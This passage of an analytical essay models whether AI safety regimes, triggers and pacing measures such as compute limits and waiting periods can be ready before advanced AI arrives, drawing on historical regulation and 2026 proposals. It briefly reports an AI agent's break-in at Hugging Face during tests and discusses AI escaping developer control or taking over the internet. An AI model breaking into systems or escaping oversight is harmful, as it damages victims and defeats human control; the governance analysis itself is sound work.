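Nobody knows L exactly either, and few forecasters think AI is equally likely to arrive in every year. A lognormal distribution handles both problems better. In this distribution, the logarithm of a length of time follows a bell curve, so a project with a median of four years is as likely to take more than eight years as less than two. That suits construction and forecasting, where people's estimates tend to be off by a multiple.

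If L and T are independent, the difference between their logarithms also follows a bell curve, and

chance of being ready = Φ( ln(mT/mL) / √(σT² + σL²) )

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| mT | Median time until arrival | 3 years |
| mL | Median build time | 2, 6 or 13 years |
| σT | Spread of the arrival time | 0.8, which gives an 80% chance of arrival between 1.1 and 8.4 years |
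| σL | Spread of the build time | 0.6, which gives a six-year build an 80% chance of taking between 2.8 and 12.9 years |
| ln | Natural logarithm | |
| Φ | Share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number | Φ(0) is 50% |

For the six-year build, ln(3/6) is −0.69. The squares of 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1, so dividing by the square root of their sum leaves −0.69 unchanged. The chance that the safeguard is ready before advanced AI is therefore Φ(−0.69), or 24 percent.

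The three build times match the recombinant DNA rules, a typical build by an existing body using known methods, and the ozone regime. The seven finished builds have a spread of about 0.8, but they involved very different kinds of work, so a spread of 0.6 seems reasonable once a planner knows which kind is needed.

The next table repeats the calculation for other median times until advanced AI arrives. One year is close to the AI Futures forecast for AI that is better than top experts, 12 years matches Ord's median, and 24 years matches the median of the surveyed experts.

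| Median time until arrival | 2-year build | 6-year build | 13-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 3 years | 66% | 24% | 7% |
| 12 years | 96% | 76% | 47% |
| 24 years | 99% | 92% | 73% |

A treaty on the scale of the Montreal Protocol would therefore probably be ready in time if the surveyed experts are right, but would almost certainly come too late if the AI Futures Project is right. A small regulator that could start work within two years has a decent chance of being ready in time in every row of the table except the top one.

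The spread of 0.8 fits the survey well, since its middle half runs from 13 to 39 years from now. Ord is much less certain, and his 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years implies a spread of about 1.4. Using 1.4 for the 12-year row lowers the two-year build's chance from 96 to 88 percent and barely changes the 13-year build's. More uncertainty moves every chance towards 50 percent, so it lowers the chance for builds that would probably finish in time and raises it for those that probably wouldn't.

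A planner who can't choose between the rows should average the chances, not the dates. If all four rows are equally likely, the six-year build has a 49 percent chance of being ready in time. The four medians average 10 years, and putting that number into the formula gives 70 percent. This is too high because averaging the dates lets very long forecasts offset very short ones. Ten extra years after a regime is finished don't make it any more ready, but if AI arrives in one year, the regime has almost no chance of being ready.

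### What a year's head start is worth

As with the two-year wait, starting a year earlier helps only if AI arrives between the two possible finishing dates. The next table shows how likely that is, assuming the build time is known exactly and the spread of arrival times stays at 0.8.

| Build time | Median arrival in 3 years | Median arrival in 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19% | 3% |
| 6 years | 5% | 6% |
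| 13 years | 0.6% | 4% |

A two-year project is worth starting now mainly because AI may come soon, and a 13-year project mainly because AI may come late. If the two median arrival times are equally likely, about 85 percent of the benefit of starting the 13-year project a year earlier comes from the case where the median is 12 years. People who expect AI in three years should therefore put most of their effort into projects they can finish in one or two years. A government with no firm view on timing should probably work on both short and long projects.

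Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. That loss is fairly small, and he suspects that people who work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more. By contrast, he thinks governments do too little to prepare for AI that comes early.

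Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most people in the field should still concentrate on short timelines. He gave a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. He argued that advanced AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, and that work done for short timelines usually remains useful if it arrives later, while the reverse is less often true.

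Greenblatt's last point probably holds for safety institutions' staff and test methods. A team that can test models two years from now can become part of a larger regulator six years from now. But an emergency measure doesn't become a treaty by itself, and if diplomats wait to see whether AI comes soon and it doesn't, they will have lost years they could have spent negotiating.

### If arrival is gradual

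The formulas treat arrival as a single date, but even people with inside information can find it hard to say whether AI has passed a particular point. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which the company reaches when AI plausibly makes capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research. In a public report in August 2026, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently, while Cotra thought it already had.

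METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. An institution that waits for everyone to agree that a threshold has been crossed may therefore lose several months. If a safeguard takes two years to build and the median arrival time for advanced AI is three years, a six-month delay lowers the chance that the safeguard is ready in time from 66 to about 57 percent.

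Gradual arrival can also leave more time than the forecasts suggest. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) observes that many people who worry little about AI expect human-level systems soon but think they will change the physical world slowly. If a harm came three years after the AI that made it possible, a median of three years until that AI would mean a median of six until the harm, and the chance that a safeguard taking six years to build is ready in time would rise from 24 to 50 percent.

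That extra time is plausible for harms that require new factories or widespread use. It is much less plausible for an AI that escapes its developer's control, since this could happen inside the developer's own computers. Mowshowitz also distinguishes the point when people can no longer change the outcome from the point when an AI takeover becomes visible. If the point of no return comes first, a regime has to be ready before any obvious disaster.

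It therefore makes more sense to calculate readiness separately for each harm. AI capable of serious hacking has already arrived, and no regime was ready for it. A regime that takes six years to build could still be ready in time for a worse harm that is probably 12 years away.

### If alarming progress speeds up politics

The second formula also assumes that T and L are independent, but rapid progress in AI may frighten legislators into working faster, so that short arrival times and short build times tend to go together. We can account for this by subtracting 2ρσTσL under the square root, where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two times. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move together perfectly.

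| Build time, with a median arrival of 3 years | Unrelated (ρ = 0) | Partly linked (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 66% | 71% |
| 6 years | 24% | 17% |
| 13 years | 7% | 2% |

If builders hurry only when AI is advancing fast, slow builds become less likely to finish in time. When a safeguard expected to take six years is ready before AI expected in three, it is usually because AI came late and the builders were quick. That combination becomes rarer because builders feel less urgency when AI is late, so the build takes longer too.

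Alarm helps much more if it also shortens the typical time needed to build a safeguard. Cutting the median from six years to three would raise the chance that the safeguard is ready in time to 50 percent. But the American railways' experience with automatic braking suggests that alarm mostly shortens the political stages and has little effect on the technical ones.

### If AI speeds up the institution

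AI could also help officials draft rules, go through thousands of public comments or write testing software. How much time this saves depends on which stages of building the safeguard it speeds up. Suppose two years of a six-year build are paperwork and four are negotiation, hiring and developing tests. If AI does the paperwork ten times faster, the build still takes 4.2 years. With a median of three years until advanced AI arrives, the chance that the safeguard is ready in time rises from 24 to 37 percent.

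AI has so far been weak at some of the work that safety regulators need most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models on the kinds of work involved in AI research, including designing new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding because a computer can check the answers, but it is much harder to check whether a safety test measures the right thing.

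These weaknesses may not last, but the chance of being ready depends on the ratio of mT to mL. If AI halved both, the six-year build would still have a 24 percent chance of being ready in time. AI improves institutions' chances only if it speeds them up more than it speeds up AI research. Deliberately slowing AI development would raise mT, and doubling mT would help exactly as much as halving mL.

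## What can be done when time is shorter than the build

Suppose a government expects dangerous AI in about three years and needs six to build a safety regime. It can start before there is enough support to finish, by drafting laws, agreeing on triggers or hiring people who can test models. It can also try to gain time through pacing, which means slowing the development of more capable AI.

### A law waiting for a disaster

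In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill to replace the weak federal drug law of 1906. Makers of patent medicines fought it, lawmakers argued over which agency should police advertising, and several versions stalled. In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a drug for treating infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. Nobody had tested the mixture for safety, and the law didn't require it. About a hundred people died, many of them children. President Roosevelt signed the new drug law on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became public.

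Having the draft ready probably didn't save four years, because opposition, not drafting, took up most of that time. Legislators can also write quickly when they are frightened. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog points out that Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, on company accounts, about eight months after the Enron scandal.

The draft seems to have helped more with the law's content. After the deaths, lawmakers added its most famous clause, which made companies give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. They could add the clause in months because the bill already covered definitions, penalties and inspections.

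The FDA's staff came from enforcing the old law, not from the draft. The agency and its predecessor had done that for three decades, so it already had the inspectors who recovered most of the elixir and the scientists who could judge new drugs. Having a draft ready also doesn't guarantee a good law. Bache's boiler bill had been available for about two years when the *Moselle* exploded in 1838, and Congress left nearly all of it out of the law it passed.

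The federal AI bills now before Congress could serve the same purpose as Copeland's. Suppose a six-year build includes two years for the statute, and a ready draft cuts that to eight months. The build still takes four years and eight months. If the median arrival time is three years, the chance of being ready in time rises from 24 to 33 percent.

A bill copied from drug law would run into other problems. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions that make drug approval workable. Each drug is an identifiable molecule, regulators know most of the ways it could harm people, and a company can hardly hide a clinical trial. Frontier AI is harder to define, its possible harms are much less certain, and several companies may contribute to one product.

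Relying on a draft law that is waiting to be passed also means accepting the first disaster. The 1937 disaster was terrible, but the country could still pass a law afterwards, which it might not be able to do after a permanent loss of control over AI.

### When a trigger has to fire

A trigger is an observable event that people agree in advance will set off a stated action. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous may still agree on what to do if a particular event happens. But the action has to be finished before the danger arrives, so the trigger has to come before the danger by at least the time the action takes.

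| Time the action takes | Arrival in January 2028 | Arrival in January 2030 | Arrival in January 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | October 2027 | October 2029 | October 2038 |
| 18 months | July 2026 | July 2028 | July 2037 |
| 6 years | January 2022 | January 2024 | January 2033 |
| 13 years | January 2015 | January 2017 | January 2026 |

Six of these twelve dates had already passed by December 2026. A six-year build triggered now would finish too late for AI that arrives in 2030.

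Most AI triggers are tied to a capability instead of a date. Suppose models' score on some dangerous skill doubles every four months, and the action being triggered takes two years. The score doubles six times in two years, so the trigger has to fire when the score is 1/64 of the dangerous level. The models will look harmless then, and acting will seem like an overreaction. If the score then starts doubling every two months, the same trigger gives only one year of warning.

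The thresholds in company safety policies seem to be much closer to the danger than this. OpenAI has pledged that if a model reaches "critical", its highest risk level, the company will pause development until it can build better controls. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July might have crossed this threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed at the time that it had.

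Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress gives more warning, but how much depends on the forecast. If the threshold were met in November 2026, institutions would have 13 months of warning if AI better than top experts arrives at the end of 2027, and more than 11 years if it arrives in 2038, Ord's median.

The Hugging Face incident could also have served as a trigger. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that a similar but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Counting from July, the incident gave about 8 to 14 months of warning, which is shorter than the SAFE AI Act's 18-month start-up period alone.

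So the companies' thresholds work for stopping a training run, which a company can do almost immediately, but they are reached too late to start building a regulator. Laws that block a model once it reaches a dangerous level without matching safeguards could have the same problem. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this approach to braking only when a car gets near a cliff, even though the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects.

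Early triggers will cause more false alarms, so it makes sense to attach preparations to them that take little money or effort, and save burdensome restrictions for clearer signs. Someone other than the developer should also decide whether a trigger has fired, since the developer bears the burden if it has.

### Capacity that is useful for any danger

Governments don't know whether the first AI disaster will involve hacking, a biological weapon or loss of control. Suppose these are equally likely, a safety regime for each takes six years to build, and half of the work is the same for all three. A government that picks one danger today has a one-in-three chance of building the right regime. If it instead spends three years on the shared work and knows by then which danger matters most, it still finishes in six years, but with the right regime. If it does nothing for those three years, it finishes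 in nine.

Testing staff are the clearest example of work that would be useful under many different rules. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) recommends that outside organisations measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and the use of computing power. Those measurements would help to enforce almost any later rule. A government can assemble a testing team in about a year, as Britain did.

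Incident reporting could be set up almost as quickly. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. An office that received reports from both victims and developers might have made the connection sooner. Legislators could copy the existing rule that requires publicly traded American companies to report serious cyber incidents within four business days.

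Testers also need access to the models. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But unlike a bank, which can't send its supervisors away, an AI company that grants access voluntarily can reduce it when the findings become damaging. Anthropic had already removed METR's most informative evidence from a public report. Legislators could make access compulsory with a short law, without first deciding which models are too dangerous.

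Some preparations don't involve AI companies. In *biosecurity state capacity*, oliviahelens describes proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for making society more resilient to biological threats. The proposals would also help against a natural epidemic.

General capacity is easy to support because it involves no prohibitions, but that is also its main weakness. The British institute can find that a model is dangerous but can't stop a company from using it. That would still require a law that lets officials act on the testers' findings.

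### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

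OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. One signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, complained that the statement played down the danger.

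A September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the companies to negotiate an independently verified pacing agreement among themselves, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

The signatories left open how pacing would work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that unless people develop good methods now, policymakers will later adopt a flawed one. That seems right, given how Congress behaved after the *Moselle* explosion.

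### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei argued in September that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

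*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The estimated effect of the waiting periods is larger if companies maintain them throughout. The last column below applies the earlier readiness formula to a two-year build, with a median of one year until AI surpasses top experts.

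| Measure | Estimated delay | Chance the build is ready |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24% |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 27% |
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 33–37% |
| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year | 50% |

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose the last measure in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They call their estimate rough and think even a year's delay would probably not be enough, so governments should use the time to build something more durable.

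Critics found Anthropic's own step, a 14-day wait, far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The wait gives Anthropic practice in running a waiting period, but it gives institutions hardly any extra time.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. A public agency with power over every company would answer much of this objection, but setting one up would take longer than getting a promise from Anthropic.

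### From a simple pause to risk limits

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four measures and suggest starting with the simplest and choosing only one of the middle two.

| Measure | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Little preparation |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, with nearly all of the safety code and results public | Auditors inside companies and regular tests of capabilities |
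| Limit on the models that can do AI research | Only models that finished training at least 9 months ago | Auditors who can see which models researchers use |
| Limit on risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Independent assessors who can estimate the risk |

They consider the risk limit the best in principle, because it rewards a company for making its methods safer, but it would be very hard to run. A limit of 1 percent a month still allows an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. Nobody can measure such a risk precisely. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimates of core melt risk could be wrong by a factor of ten. Westover adds that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors under commercial pressure might approve one anyway.

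Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require pacing immediately, with little setup time. The technical part of that claim is plausible, since OpenAI paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face incident. The legal part is more doubtful. The commenter who mentioned Sarbanes–Oxley argues that no existing statute explicitly covers limits on training, and expects it to take four to six years to get from starting work on a new law to an enforceable rule.

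Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and that the government was already restricting models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. A short pause therefore seems possible under existing powers, but companies might defeat a longer one in court.

### Hidden computing power

A company could evade most of these measures by doing forbidden research on computers that auditors don't know about. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) therefore wants companies to start by reporting how they use their computing power, with outside auditors checking the reports. He thinks nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips depends on this.

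He also warns against delaying only large training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, so the next permitted run could bring a sudden jump in capabilities. Rivals could also steal the unused methods.

In the detailed version of the plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe audits in which the company would log every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It would then sort the jobs into categories, such as serving customers and improving capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In their example, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 percent before pacing to 19 percent afterwards, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

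The sorting is harder than the counting because some safety research also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15 percent limit might be using 21 percent, but the limit would still slow it down a good deal.

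### Gan's model of safety research

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks where the computing power for more safety research should come from. Gan models a single company during the period when AI progress is fastest, and assumes a regulator can see how the company uses its computing power and enforce limits on that use. Gan takes several numbers from an AI Futures Project example and doesn't present them as estimates.

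| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Time from AI that automates coding to AI better than top experts | 18 months at full speed |
| Computing power | Doubles every 6 months |
| How the company divides it | 50% capabilities research, 5% safety research, 45% customers |
| Chance of losing control of AI at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a milder case |
| Effect of a 12-month pause at the start | Lowers the 75% to 40% |
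| Services customers can lose | 11.5% of what they would get during the 18 months |
| Longest delay allowed for any capability | 12 months |

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. If s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research,

speed of learning = ½ + ½√(s / 5%)

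Learning speed is 1 when safety gets the original 5 percent of computing power. If the company takes computing power from customers and raises the safety share to 14.8 percent throughout, learning speeds up by 36 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and reduces the share later, the chance falls to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. Early knowledge is more useful because most of the danger still lies ahead, and diverting a given share early takes less from customers because the company has less computing power then.

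In the milder case, the same plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. The plan removes about half of the total hazard in both cases, although the chance of catastrophe falls by different amounts. Gan calculates that chance as 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard. The plan reduces H from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

This plan doesn't delay AI, so it gives institutions no extra time. Taking computing power from capabilities research would give them some. If the company halves the share for capabilities research, the period lasts about 22 months instead of 18. The gain is small because Gan assumes that research speed depends on the square root of computing power, and because the company's total computing power keeps growing.

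Taking computing power from customers is cheaper than taking it from capabilities research if customers can use what the research no longer needs at the end of the period. Taking it from research becomes cheaper if research uses more than about 64 percent of all computing power. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64 percent.

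The biggest uncertainty is whether more safety research would work as well as the model assumes. Gan set the productivity of that research so that a year's pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Nobody has measured its real productivity, so the model is more useful for comparing plans than for predicting disaster.

### China

A country that slows down alone may let a rival overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and policymakers fear China would do this, and that Chinese models are already catching up.

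Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If the American lab limited capabilities research to 15 percent of its computing power, it could still match a Chinese lab that used about half of its own for research. It would probably fall behind if the Chinese lab used much more.

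Parrack also thinks pacing may slow development only a little, because accidents have already forced OpenAI to stop work. Lifland and colleagues note that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal.

These replies suggest that a short slowdown is tolerable, but not a long one. Lifland thinks safety requires slowing progress for many years. That is far longer than the American lead, so he thinks it would take a deal with China. He would pause AI research now to show that the United States is serious, then negotiate. Past safeguards and treaties took well over a decade to build, so a one-year pause would probably be too short to finish a similar one. A simpler agreement between the two governments might be quicker.

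### Lost benefits

Slowing AI could also delay cures, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that a pause would frighten investors and be very hard to reverse. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market depends on optimism about AI, which makes this worry more credible.

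In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that people would be unlikely to forget such a useful technology and that too little regulation is much more dangerous than too much. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball says that the slowdown he has in mind would be temporary and that progress would still be much faster than it is today.

A company can pace development by moving computing power from capabilities research to its customers, which gives them more use of the models that already exist. This delays better models, but the company keeps earning money and can speed up again later. The loss seems much smaller than that from the long stop wolajacy fears.

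### How long each measure takes

These build times are rough estimates based on the earlier cases and on what companies and governments have already done with AI. They assume that someone with authority wants the measure and starts now.

| Measure | Build time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own pause or waiting period | Days | OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Pause ordered by a government | Weeks under existing powers; about 8 months with an emergency law | Export controls in 2026; the 1938 drug law |
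| Testing staff | About 1 year | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Incident reporting and legal access to models | 1–2 years | State laws in California and New York |
| Audited limits on computing power or on the models used for research | 1–3 years | A short law, plus audits that nobody has tried at this scale |
| Law drafted in advance | About 8 months after a disaster, plus 2–6 years for rules, tests and staff | The 1938 drug law; regimes built by existing bodies |
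| Trigger | As long as the action it sets off | Arrival date minus build time |
| Risk limits with outside assessors | 10 years or more | Reactor design, and the slow adoption of nuclear risk assessment |
| International agreement with inspections | 10–25 years; perhaps less between two governments | The ozone treaty and nuclear safeguards |
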